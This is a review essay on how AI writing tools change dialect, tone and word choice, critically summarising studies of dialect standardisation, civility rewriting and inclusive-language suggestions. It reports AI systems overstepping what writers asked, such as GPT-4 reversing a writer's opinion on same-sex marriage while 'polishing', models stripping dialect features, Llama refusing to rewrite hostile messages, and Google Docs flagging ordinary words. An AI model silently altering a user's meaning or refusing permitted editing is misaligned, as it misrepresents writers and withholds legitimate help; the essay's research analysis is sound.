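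A careless edit of African American English (AAE) can change a sentence's meaning as well as its dialect. Rewriting "Ain't nobody coming to fix that light" as "Isn't anybody coming to fix that light?" turns a complaint into a question. With some other features of AAE, replacing the dialect form with the standard form it most resembles changes the claim. "He be working late" describes a habit, so changing "be" to "is" makes it a statement about tonight.

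### Which wording models favour

Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, tested six open models with 14 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They used tweets that an earlier project had linked to African American accounts by location and social network. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into Standard American English (SAE), then translated the SAE version back into African American English (AAE). This produced 17,479 triplets, each with an original tweet, an SAE version and a back-translation.

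Three native AAE speakers on the research team checked 2,000 of the triplets. When they judged whether the SAE version had kept the tweet's meaning, all three gave the same answer, whether yes or no, 91.3% of the time.

The back-translations help to separate a model's bias from Gemini's translation errors. If a model labels a tweet "negative" and its SAE version "positive", the cause could be the dialect, or Gemini could have changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues had each model label the sentiment of all three versions. They then kept only the cases in which the original and the back-translation had the same label and the annotators had found the back-translation natural. Anything that Gemini lost on the way into SAE would usually be missing from the back-translation too, so matching labels suggest that the SAE version kept what mattered. The measure, conditional Dialect Group Invariance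 (cDGI), is the share of these cases in which the SAE version also has the same label:

cDGI = *P*(AAE label = SAE label | AAE label = back-translation label)

The models scored between 0.53 and 0.87, where 1 would mean that switching to SAE never changed the label. Without the filter, their scores were only 0.01 to 0.09 lower, so translation errors explain little of the disagreement. The scores for Llama and DeepSeek are the hardest to interpret because both models also often changed their label between the two AAE versions. Any rewording might change some labels, and the study didn't compare two SAE wordings to show how many.

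Labelling sentiment is very different from writing, so Wu and colleagues also split each tweet in two and compared possible endings. After the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The table gives the cDGI scores and how often each model chose the SAE ending when asked which was best.

| Model | cDGI | SAE ending chosen after an SAE opening | SAE ending chosen after an AAE opening |
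|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.87 | 66% | 37% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.83 | 79% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.82 | 71% | 57% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 0.79 | 80% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 0.58 | 49% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 61% | 55% |

After an AAE opening, four models chose SAE endings more often than AAE ones, Gemma mostly chose AAE, and DeepSeek chose each about equally often whatever the opening. Wu and colleagues base their statement that all six models prefer SAE on a different measure, perplexity. By that measure, the SAE endings were more predictable to every model, even after an AAE opening.

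The choices also depended on where the researchers cut the tweets. After an AAE opening, Phi-4 chose the AAE ending 40% of the time with their preferred cuts and 60% of the time with cuts at the midpoint. The researchers attribute the difference to endings from the other dialect that repeated or skipped words where the two parts met, and they put more weight on the models' probabilities than on the choices.

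Those probabilities may reflect who wrote the endings as well as their dialect. People wrote the AAE endings and Gemini wrote the SAE ones, and language models generally assign higher probabilities to machine-written prose than to people's tweets. Some of the tweets also contain spellings such as "My Fone Kno Me So Well", which have little to do with AAE grammar. Repeating the test with Gemini's back-translations as the AAE endings would help separate dialect from typing habits.

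To find out which features mattered most, Wu and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of the AAE ending from that of the SAE ending, and added the results for the two openings. They compared tweets with four types of AAE feature:

- auxiliaries, as in "we was"
- markers of habit or completion, as in "he be working"
- words placed before the verb, as in "she done finished"
- clause-level grammar, especially negative concord

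Clause-level grammar was associated with the strongest preference for SAE in all six models. However, log-probabilities are summed over all tokens, so longer endings tend to produce larger differences, and the four groups contain different tweets. Changing one feature at a time within the same sentence would be a cleaner test.

The results apply most directly to autocomplete, where software proposes the next few words, because no model in these tests edited text. A rewriting tool could still copy "ain't nobody" from the draft. The study gives a good reason to look for standardising edits, particularly of negative concord, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

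Recognising the dialect doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, used transcripts of interviews between Black Americans who knew each other well. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best detector of AAE in the study, identifying five features with an F1 score of up to 0.91 with its reasoning mode on. But it also used AAE the least when asked to continue the conversation, with at least one of those features in only 5.0% of its turns, compared with 7.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 14% for the real speakers. The human figure comes from just 100 turns, so the size of the gap between the models and the speakers is uncertain.

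### Edits to Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English

*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) tested actual rewriting. The researchers collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, of which 601 were in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean English, 89 in Nigerian English and 539 in American English. Five open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rewrote every text under three requests, producing 22,350 outputs. The researchers then searched the outputs for 108 markers of the three non-American varieties.

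The baseline request was to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct". The table shows what share of the markers the models removed in response, for all five models combined.

| Type of marker | Examples | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social relations | "kindly", "Respected sir", "lah" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "discuss about" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "prepone" (move earlier), "chope" (reserve a seat) | 37.1% |
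| All markers | | 53.1% |

The Singaporean particle "lah" adjusts how assertive a sentence sounds, and "my dear" can signal solidarity in Nigerian English. In Indian English, "kindly" can convey respect for someone senior, and a model that changes it to "please" keeps the request but loses some of that deference. A model also changed "Respected sir" to "Hello", which might make an employee writing to a senior official seem rude, although the tool was supposed to make the message more professional.

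Some of the other edits are easier to defend, because the request mentioned grammar and many teachers of English would change "discuss about" to "discuss". Whether that is a correction or a loss depends on which variety of English the writer was aiming for.

Navneet and colleagues' headline figure is much lower, at 10.26% of markers. This is an average per text across all three requests. They say they excluded texts without markers, but their sample sizes match the full set of 1,490 texts, which contained only 624 markers in total. The average appears to include texts that had no markers and count them as having lost none. The 53.1% figure is a better guide to what happens when someone who writes "do the needful" asks for a more professional version.

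The same dilution affects the figures for individual models, but the models can still be compared. Mistral-7B removed the most markers, 20.5% on average, and Qwen3-8B the fewest, 3.5%. But Qwen's outputs were the least similar to the originals, with a mean similarity score of 0.59 against 0.86 for Mistral, so it may have kept the markers while changing other things. The researchers did not report removal rates by country, and with only 89 Nigerian texts, a comparison between varieties would have been unreliable.

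Asking models to improve clarity and grammar "while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions" lowered the average removal rate by 29% relative to the baseline. If the same reduction applied to individual markers, about 38 in 100 would still disappear. Part of the reduction came from dropping the word "professional", since a request only to improve clarity and grammar lowered the rate by 19%.

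The improvement may also be partly superficial. When the prompt asked for preservation, the rate of what the researchers call false preservation rose from 8% to 23% in Mistral's outputs. In these cases the word "kindly" survives, but the sentence around it no longer conveys deference. No speakers of the three varieties rated the outputs, so it is hard to know how often readers would notice.

Navneet and colleagues conclude that writers need not choose between identity and clarity, because the preservation request did not lower the similarity scores. Those scores measure closeness to the original, so a rewrite that keeps more of the original's words will score higher. They are weak evidence of whether an American client would understand "do the needful". Clarity and local phrasing may well be compatible in most emails, but showing that would require testing the emails on readers.

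### Writing with American suggestions

Autocomplete can have a similar effect while people are still writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some people in each group, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

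The average similarity between an Indian text and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Suggestions moved Indians' writing toward Americans' unaided writing more than they moved Americans' writing toward Indians'. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the writer's country fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. For the emails, which contain few references to food or festivals, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely better than guessing "Indian" every time.

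Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence. The suggestions reduced the errors flagged by a grammar checker by similar amounts in both groups. If they had mainly corrected Indian English, errors would have fallen more among the Indians. The content changed as well. One participant without suggestions described Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg, raita and date chutney, while another with suggestions praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices". GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and three Indian participants who had suggestions wrote about sushi, while none did without them.

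Numbers that small could be chance. The statistical tests on similarity also overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat 2,784 pairs of texts as independent when only 53 people wrote them. The general direction is credible, since the similarity scores, the classifier results and the content of the essays are consistent. But GPT-4o is an old model, and accepting a suggestion mid-sentence differs from approving a rewrite.

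With suggestions, the Indian participants finished 35% faster and the Americans 30% faster, a difference that could easily be chance. When Agarwal and colleagues say that Americans benefited more, they mean the gain per accepted suggestion. Indians accepted more suggestions and modified them in more of the tasks, so they did more work for a similar time saving.

### Whether standardising helps the writer

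For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Participants said the tools failed to recognise names and expressions common in their communities, and they found the corrections hurtful and alienating. One phrase from the interviews was "it wasn't built for us". Some feared that the tools would further marginalise Black culture. Many also valued the tools' help with style and with sounding professional.

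A study like this can show that a reaction exists and why someone has it. It also shows that one person can resent a tool and still find it useful, which a survey question might miss. But it cannot show how common any reaction is. Even a random sample of 13 could miss a view held by one person in five, and this sample wasn't random. Basoah and colleagues recruited through the lead author's social media accounts, group chats and university channels, and accepted only people who had already used such tools. Twelve of the 13 participants were under 35, and ten had at least a bachelor's degree. Older people, and those who dislike the tools too much to use them, might have reported a different mix of reactions.

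The mixed feelings reflect a serious case for standardising. A prejudiced reader may reject someone who writes a cover letter in AAE, and a tool that rewrites the letter in SAE offers some protection. De Timmerman and colleagues note that schools routinely assess AAE-speaking children against standard norms, and that court reporters transcribe AAE far less accurately than their certification requires. Röttger and colleagues found that readers mistakenly thought AI-assisted writers were better educated and richer, which could be welcome to writers whom readers tend to underestimate.

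People who learned English as a second language may gain even more. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) cites evidence that non-native speakers use language models for research papers more than native speakers do. Many of them want their drafts turned into standard academic English, and a human editor who could do that would be expensive. Telling them to value their local phrasing will not help much if a journal rejects the paper.

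Using AI to remove dialect gives writers limited protection, because readers may penalise them for using AI instead of for their dialect. An abstract in the US National Science Foundation's repository describes three experiments in which people judged fictional freelance writers. Suspicion that a writer had used AI lowered ratings of the writing and the chance of being hired, regardless of the writer's group.

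The main reply to the case for standardising is that it shouldn't be the default. Writers who want SAE can ask for it, but someone who asks a model to "polish this" may not expect to lose a dialect along with the typos. Many won't restore what they lose, given that the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study edited the AI's paragraph less than a quarter of the time. De Timmerman and colleagues add that if speakers of a dialect must ask for equal treatment, the extra work falls on people whom these systems already serve badly.

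Preserving everything by default would cause other problems. A learner who writes "discuss about" by mistake wants the tool to fix it, while an Indian professional may regard the phrase as normal, and the tool can't tell from the sentence alone which of them wrote it. Guessing the writer's background is also risky, because participants in Basoah and colleagues' study disliked tools that seemed to make assumptions about them. Letting writers choose a variety of English is better. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) notes that Grammarly, a popular writing assistant, already lists Indian English as an option.

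Asking for a particular variety works only if the model can write it well. The same discussion of academic writing includes a ChatGPT paragraph in "Nigerian English" with features so exaggerated that it no longer reads as academic. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, found that three models asked to write in AAE usually underused or misused its grammar, and that the models' invented life stories relied on stereotypes such as absent fathers and basketball as an escape. De Timmerman and colleagues report that Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, found that telling a model to match a writer's variety made stereotyping worse.

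A polishing tool seldom needs to write in a dialect, because the writer has already done so. It needs to leave those words alone while it fixes the spelling around them, which is much easier than imitating the dialect. A sensible default would be to correct only what is wrong in the writer's own dialect and to offer a standard version as a separate choice. If a complaint about a street light said "Ain't nobody comign to fix that light", the tool would correct "comign" and leave "ain't nobody" alone.

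## What civility rewriting removes and from whom

A civility rewriter is supposed to soften a message, but it may also weaken the writer's point or soften one group's messages more than another group's equally rude ones. Researchers have studied the first problem much more than the second.

### An experiment with arguments about guns

The best case for civility tools comes from an experiment that Argyle, Bail and colleagues ran in October 2022 and reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023). They recruited 1,574 Americans and paired each person who wanted stricter gun laws with one who thought the laws were about right or too strict. The pairs discussed gun policy in an online chat.

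In randomly chosen conversations, GPT-3 intercepted one person's messages before they were sent and suggested three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit it or keep the original. The suggestions came with the first message longer than four words and then at every other turn, whether or not the message was rude.

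Writers accepted 1,798 of the 2,742 suggestions, or about two-thirds. The same article also reports that rephrasings replaced 899 original messages, exactly half of 1,798, and doesn't explain the difference. People whose partner had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without the tool. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' right to argue their case, and about 6 points more willing in chats long enough for four suggestions. Participants' views on gun policy changed no more than without the tool.

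These benefits were modest, and the researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. Still, the tool made arguments between strangers go slightly better without persuading anyone to change sides, which is what its defenders hope for.

The benefit may have come from adding signs of listening rather than from removing rudeness. About 60% of the accepted suggestions restated or validated the partner's view, and only 40% focused on politeness. Argyle and colleagues aimed to make people feel understood, partly because of concerns that earlier work had overemphasized civility.

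The experiment also doesn't show whether the rewrites kept each writer's position. Argyle and colleagues sorted the messages into topics such as "Stricter gun laws" and "Self-defense and protection" and found nearly the same mix before and after rewriting, which shows that GPT-3 didn't change the subject. But "Background checks won't stop anyone" and "I see your point, and background checks might stop a few people" are about the same subject, and only the first rejects background checks. Such changes are a concern because the rephrased messages contained more hedges and expressions of agreement than the originals.

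The stable policy views don't show whether GPT-3 weakened the arguments in people's messages either, because they reflect only what people believed after the chat. The article also doesn't report separate results for people who wanted stricter laws and people who didn't, so the published averages might have looked the same even if GPT-3 had weakened mostly one side's arguments.

### Softening a post or deleting it

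Civility rewriting appears to distort political discussion less than deleting toxic posts does. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, studied 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of US accounts. Deleting every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.8 distorted the discussion about as much as removing 4 of its 67 topics. Deleting tweets at random caused no such distortion. The distortion was smaller when a language model rephrased the toxic tweets instead.

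The distortion arises because people discuss some topics in toxic language more often than others. Even a perfect toxicity detector would remove more posts about those topics, so people who care about them would lose more of the conversation. *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024) argues that platforms that fear legal liability may delete posts whenever they are in doubt, and that rewriting could keep some of those posts online.

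Habibi and colleagues measured distortion with the Bhattacharyya distance, which compares two collections of text embeddings by their average and their spread. If each text had only one number, with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each collection, the distance would be

*D* = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / [4(σ₁² + σ₂²)] + ½ ln[(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2σ₁σ₂)]

The first term grows when the average text changes, and the second when the variety of texts changes. The distance is zero if neither does.

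This is a sensible way to detect missing topics, but it can't show that each writer's opinion survived. Suppose a rewriter turned 1,000 posts against gun control into posts for it, and 1,000 posts for it into posts against it. The average and the spread would barely change, even though all 2,000 posts would misrepresent their writers' opinions. The results therefore support rewriting over deletion as a way to keep subjects in the discussion, but they don't show that rewriting treats both sides equally.

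### How much hostility survives

Polishing can remove hostility even when nobody asks for civility. Chen and Chen describe the loss with a measure called retention, which is based on how closely a classifier's toxicity ranking matches human ratings of the original messages:

retention = correlation using polished text / correlation using original text

Llama-3.1-8B's polishing lowered the correlation from 0.830 to 0.345, which gives the 42% mentioned earlier.

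Across 14 combinations of model and request, changing another 10% of a message's tokens lowered toxicity retention by about 9.7 percentage points, politeness retention by 7.8 points, and topic retention by less than one point. The loss also depends on which words a system changes. Translating messages into German and back changed 21% of the tokens, which at the average rate would leave about 80% of the toxicity signal, but 92% survived. Polishing tends to remove swearing and repeated exclamation marks, which translation does not target.

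The request made a large difference, as this table of two of the models shows.

| Model | Request | Tokens changed | Toxicity signal kept | Politeness signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Correct the grammar only | 3% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | Polish | 10% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | Polish but keep the exact tone | 2% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | Make it more professional | 29% | 60% | 81% |
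| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct the grammar only | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Polish | 36% | 42% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Polish but keep the exact tone | 37% | 64% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Make it more professional | 63% | 28% | 42% |

A writer who wants to fix spelling but keep an angry tone is better off asking only for grammar corrections. Asking Llama to keep the writer's "exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity" helped, but Llama still removed about a third of the toxicity signal.

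Readers can't learn to see through polished messages when polishing removes the differences between them. Llama often turned messages of very different hostility into nearly the same text. Human raters had given two comments toxicity scores of 0.17 and 0.89. After polishing, the classifier scored them 0.04 and 0.01, so the more hostile comment now seemed slightly milder. If polishing had lowered every message's apparent hostility by the same amount, the order would have stayed the same and readers could have adjusted.

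To estimate how much of the loss could be recovered, Chen and Chen retrained the classifier on polished messages. Its correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.345 to 0.533, recovering 39% of the drop from 0.830. When a language model was told that the messages had been polished and was asked to judge what the original writer felt, it recovered only 6% of its own loss. A more capable model might do better, and the study didn't test human readers, who might also know the sender.

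Most of the drop in perceived toxicity came from the most hostile messages. Llama's polishing lowered the perceived toxicity of the most toxic fifth by 1.88 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for the least toxic fifth. Llama also refused to rewrite 7.5% of the toxicity set, nearly all of it hostile, while the Qwen models refused at most 0.1%. People whose messages most need softening may therefore get no help from a model like Llama.

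Chen and Chen did not break down their results by party, dialect or identity. Their toxicity messages came from Civil Comments, a public collection in which some comments are labeled with the groups they mention, so someone could compare, for example, comments about Muslims with comments about Christians. They couldn't use the collection to compare authors, because it doesn't record their politics or dialect.

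Civility rewriting would probably remove more from a group whose messages are more often hostile, but how often each group is hostile varies with the setting. *F*** You Biden* cites research finding that both parties' accounts posted more toxic replies to opponents than to allies on Twitter in 2020, and that the difference was greater for Democrats. Toxicity scores that mistake African American English for hostility would further complicate the comparison.

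### When the opinion changes too

In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing what civility rewriting does to people's opinions. They asked Indian and American participants to reply to hostile Reddit threads about gay people and about Muslims. One group wrote drafts, then chose from instructions such as "Use polite and respectful tone" to have GPT-4 make the drafts more constructive. GPT-4 also received each writer's stance on the issue, which should have made that stance easier to preserve.

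Among writers who used the suggestions, average toxicity fell from 0.18 to 0.08. Their comments also became much more cheerful, with the average sentiment score rising from 0.12 to 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1. The rewrites were about 50% longer. Participants accepted 62% of the suggestions without changes, often because they thought GPT-4 had expressed their points more clearly.

Shahid and colleagues read the rewrites and found 12 cases (12.7%) in which GPT-4 had changed the writer's opinion, especially when the writer's position lay between full support and full opposition. An Indian participant supported respecting gay people and protecting their rights but opposed legalising same-sex marriage. GPT-4's version supported legalisation. Another participant described Muslims as "hardcore" compared with followers of other religions. GPT-4 changed this to "deep-seated religious commitment",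 which turned a criticism into something close to praise.

Both of these writers held conservative views on the issue, but two complaints aren't enough to show that GPT-4 treated conservatives worse. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 changed opinions on each side. The sample was also uneven, since 75% of the Americans in the writing task supported same-sex marriage and only 15% opposed it. Some writers may have asked for moderation, because 12% of the instructions participants chose told GPT-4 to balance contrasting views and take a middle ground.

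Another part of the study suggests why a model might moderate opinions without being asked. Participants and GPT-4 each compared pairs of comments that took the same stance, one arguing step by step and the other weighing different viewpoints. GPT-4 chose the comment that weighed viewpoints as more constructive 84% of the time, and people did so 68% of the time. When explaining their choices, people put more weight on facts and solutions, while GPT-4 put more on politeness and balance. A model with that preference may try to correct a one-sided argument even when it is courteous.

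Rewriting can also make a mild message harsher. Basoah and colleagues quote a Black participant whose message about spilled coffee came back with a stern passage about taking responsibility. The participant felt the intended tone had faded and the result sounded "like a script". A classifier that checked only for insults would not have detected the problem.

### Political comments after ChatGPT

Another approach is to look for changes in real political discussion. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, collected 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The researchers compared the three months before that date with the three months after it, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

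estimated effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

They also adjusted for each commenter's usual level, so that a change in who was commenting would not by itself look like a change in tone.

Hostility fell by 0.0039 for liberal-leaning authors and 0.0043 for conservative-leaning ones. The two declines are too similar to tell apart, and both are tiny, at about 3% of the standard deviation between comments. Toxicity, which averaged 0.173, fell by 0.0022 and 0.0017 respectively, and neither change was significant at the 5% level. Wang and colleagues describe the toxicity decline as enough to move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile. But the median comment scored only 0.003 and a quarter of all comments scored about 0.001 or less, so comments at both ranks are about equally harmless.

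The comparison can show that the forum's tone changed more around November 30 in one year than in the other. That difference can be attributed to ChatGPT only if the two changes would otherwise have been the same. This is doubtful, because the United States held midterm elections on November 8, 2022, and no national elections in November 2021. Political arguments may have cooled after the vote. Wang and colleagues tested other possible dates, including that of the midterms, but they describe these tests only for political slant, not for hostility.

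The differences between users also make ChatGPT a less convincing explanation. Hostility fell roughly three times as much among the most active tenth of authors as among everyone else. Yet it was the less active authors whose comments became longer and more predictable, as expected if they had started using ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms, so that people writing unaided became more civil too. This is possible, but people may also have generally calmed down after an election, which wouldn't require anyone to use ChatGPT.

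Their method of identifying AI-assisted comments is not reliable enough to settle the question. The detector gave the average comment in the sample only a 28.6% chance of being human-written, although most of the comments predate ChatGPT. The measure of hostility is also indirect. It compares the average meaning of a comment's words with that of the word "hate", so it could mistake a change of topic for a change in hostility.

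The division into political camps is weaker still. Wang and colleagues classified authors by how often they used phrases associated with Democrats or Republicans in the 2021 Congressional Record. "Voter ID laws" counts as a Republican phrase, so a liberal who often attacks such laws might be classified as conservative-leaning. They compared their score with seven other political classifiers, and the closest match explained only about 0.1% of the variation between comments. The similar declines in both camps are therefore poor evidence that civility rewriting treats conservatives and liberals alike. The study also has no record of anyone's draft, so it can't show what a tool removed.

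### What nobody has compared

No published study seems to have run matched texts from different parties, dialects or identity groups through a civility rewriter and compared the edits. Existing work shows that toxicity scores often penalise African American English and some mentions of minorities, and that polishing can shift political opinions. Both findings give good reason to suspect that civility edits are unequal. But a biased toxicity score may not lead to unequal edits, and a rewriter with a fair score could still replace one side's arguments with milder ones.

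A test would need two types of matched pair. In the first, both messages contain the same insult, such as "Only an idiot would ban these rifles" and "Only an idiot would sell these rifles". An auditor could check whether the tool removes "idiot" from both, keeps both positions equally firm, and refuses neither. In the second type, the messages are blunt but contain no insult, such as "Abortion kills children" and "Abortion bans kill women". If the tool leaves one unchanged and rewrites the other as "Abortion raises difficult questions", it is favoring one view of abortion rather than applying a standard of politeness.

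To test for dialect bias, the auditor could write the same rude complaint in AAE and SAE. A fair edit would remove the insult from both and keep negative concord in the AAE version. To test for identity bias, the auditor could direct the same insult at several groups. Wang and Song found that some models missed hateful statements about women, which suggests that this test might show models editing too little for some targets as well as too much for others.

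The test should also record how often each group of writers accepts the suggestions. Suppose a tool suggests softer wording for 40 of every 100 posts from each of two groups, but one group accepts 80% of the suggestions and the other accepts 50%. Readers would then see 32 softened posts per 100 from the first group and 20 from the second. Argyle and colleagues report acceptance only for their participants as a whole, so it is unknown whether supporters and opponents of stricter gun laws accepted suggestions equally often.

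### Whether civility is a fair standard

Even a perfectly consistent tool would not satisfy everyone, because people disagree about whether public speech should be civil. Defenders of civility usually begin with the people who receive abuse. According to a Pew Research Center survey cited by BYU, the Utah university where most of Argyle's co-authors worked, 41% of American adults have experienced online harassment, and one in five say it was over their political views. Habibi and colleagues cite research that toxic language discourages people from joining discussions and disproportionately silences minorities. On this view, a forum without civility rules favours people who can tolerate abuse.

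Defenders also argue that citizens owe their opponents reasons. An insult rarely gives one, and it makes the reasons around it easier to ignore. Someone who writes "You closed our school without asking a single parent" is plainly angry, but attacks a decision and tells the council what was wrong with it. Adding "you morons" would give the council nothing more to answer.

The main objection is that anger can be part of a grievance. For example, a supporter of police reform might post, "They murdered my cousin and you people are crying about a broken window." A civility tool might return, "I am saddened by my cousin's death and feel that the focus on property damage is misplaced." This removes the accusation that the police committed murder along with the jibe about crying. It also makes the writer seem sadder and calmer than they were. A rule against heated language therefore affects people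 who have something to be angry about more than those who don't.

Conservatives complain instead that tools treat moral disapproval as hatred. The Indian participant who opposed same-sex marriage had already written respectfully about gay people, so GPT-4 had little rudeness to correct, but its rewrite reversed the participant's view on marriage. Some people consider opposition to same-sex marriage demeaning even when it is polite. They may be right, but a tool that acts on that belief takes a side on marriage, and its makers shouldn't describe it as a tool for civility.

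Abusive words can also appear in posts that abuse nobody. Someone who reports a slur that a stranger shouted at her may need to quote it, and replacing it with "offensive language" hides how serious the incident was. Habibi and colleagues note that moderation can wrongly target people who describe their experiences of racism. Members of a group may also use a slur among themselves to show affection or defiance, and the same replacement then implies that the writer did something wrong.

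These examples are mostly evidence of bad editing, not arguments against civility. A careful editor would keep "murdered", remove only the jibe, and recognise a quotation, which gives developers a reasonable target. But some words are both accusations and insults, such as "murderer" when a protester uses it of a police officer or an opponent of abortion uses it of a doctor. In both cases, removing the word weakens the central claim, and keeping it leaves a personal attack in place. To be consistent, a model would at least have to make the same choice for both.

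Softening can also harm the people it is meant to protect, because they may need to know who is hostile to them. Chen and Chen simulated a moderator who ranks messages by toxicity when half of the senders have polished theirs with Llama. The ranking identified 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided but only 6% of those who had polished their messages. If the writer still means harm, polite wording may make it harder to report a harasser or take a threat seriously.

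Letting readers control the softening reduces some of these problems. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a browser extension that rewrites harmful posts only for the person who installs it. Participants in its two user studies valued being able to stay in communities they would otherwise have avoided. This fits the defence of civility better than editing the post for everyone, since most of the promised benefit goes to readers, and everyone else can still read the original. However, the writer never sees the altered version and can't correct it if the model has changed the argument.

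## Editing for inclusive and neutral wording

Inclusive-language editing and neutral rewriting can replace words even in polite, grammatical text. Somebody has to decide which words to replace, and political opponents often disagree about the choice.

"Illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant" can describe the same person. "Illegal alien" stresses that the person broke the law, and "alien" is the word used in US immigration statutes. "Undocumented immigrant" suggests that the person lacks papers, which sounds like a problem that paperwork could fix. In "deport illegal aliens", the word "illegal" also gives a reason for the deportation. A tool that changed the phrase to "deport undocumented immigrants" would keep the demand but weaken the reason for it.

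### From word lists to whole sentences

The simplest inclusive-language editor is a list of terms and their replacements. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) draws on a list that pairs gendered terms with neutral equivalents. Anyone can read such a list and object to an entry, but a list ignores context. "Actor" can mean a man or anyone who acts, so when the researchers had GPT-4o write example sentences, they required a pronoun in each one to make the meaning clear.

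Swapping single words also fails in languages where other words in the sentence have to agree with them. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) includes a procedure for Polish. The model identifies the genre and the inclusive forms that suit it, finds the exclusionary expressions, replaces them, and adjusts the dependent words to keep the sentence grammatical. For example, it should change "Dyrektor Kwiatkowska", which gives a female director a masculine title, to "Dyrektorka Kwiatkowska". The instructions also classify "pacjenci", a masculine plural for patients of both sexes, as exclusionary. A Polish speaker who regards that plural as neutral would disagree with this rule even if the model applied it correctly.

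Newer tools combine marking and rewriting. *UnBias-Plus* (2026) describes a fine-tuned language model that marks each phrase it classifies as biased, rates the severity, explains the problem and suggests a replacement. The model also returns a neutral version of the whole text. Writers can accept or reject each suggested replacement separately, which is much harder with a full rewrite.

### The Google Docs suggestions

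On March 31, Google (2022) announced new writing suggestions for some business and education users of Google Docs. Some were for concise phrasing or the active voice, while others proposed "more inclusive words or phrases" or warned about potentially inappropriate ones. A purple underline marked the words, and the writer could accept or reject the suggestion. The features were on by default, but users could turn them off.

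Within weeks, journalists were finding odd results. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the tool suggested "police officers" for "policeman" and "stay-at-home-spouse" for "housewife". The Daily Mail found that it flagged "landlord" and suggested "for all humankind" in John F. Kennedy's inaugural address. An editor at Vice got a warning for typing "motherboard". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 177* lists five press reports on the feature and summarises critics' view of it as obtrusive and unnecessary speech-policing.

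The Daily Mail also pasted in an interview in which David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, used racial slurs and talked about hunting Black people, and got no warnings. Google's spokesperson told The Washington Times that the feature worked "like a thesaurus or spell checker", using millions of common phrases. Such a system might well miss a threat made in ordinary words. It is harder to see why it missed the slurs, since Google had announced a separate warning for inappropriate words.

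Conservative critics called the feature censorship. Chris Talgo of the Heartland Institute saw it as a step towards "even greater Big Tech censorship", and Tamra Farah of Moms for America thought it would control how schoolchildren express themselves. Jonathan Zimmerman, a historian of education at the University of Pennsylvania, did not object to suggestions that writers could ignore, but said the real problem arises "when our institutions require them". Texas State's review of course wording came closer to such a requirement, although it mostly affected the vocabulary of the academic left. "Censorship" is too strong a word for an underline that users can switch off, but the choice of default still matters because people accept a large share of writing tools' suggestions.

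On April 25, Google told The Washington Times that it had paused the inclusive-language suggestions for review because of concerns that they could "over or undercorrect certain phrases". On May 20, Google added a note to its announcement saying it had paused the rollout of the whole set of features to "evaluate and optimize performance". People in the early trial kept access to the features.

Nobody measured whether the tool was politically biased, though the case is often cited as proof that it was. Journalists were looking for absurd examples, and "motherboard" isn't a conservative word. A fair test would have involved entering loaded terms from both sides, such as "illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant", or "death tax" and "tax breaks for the rich", and counting the warnings. The complaint about the rule itself is stronger, because someone who thinks "mankind" already includes women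 will see "humankind" as a correction of their views, and the tool presented it alongside advice on concise phrasing.

It is unclear how many people see these suggestions now. Davidson College's undated help page, *Google Docs*, lists inclusive language among the current features, but the page may be old. Google has also added "Help me write", which generates text, and warns on a help page that its suggestions "don't represent Google's views". Word choices are harder to notice in generated text, because if a model tends to write "humankind", no underline shows the user that there was a choice.

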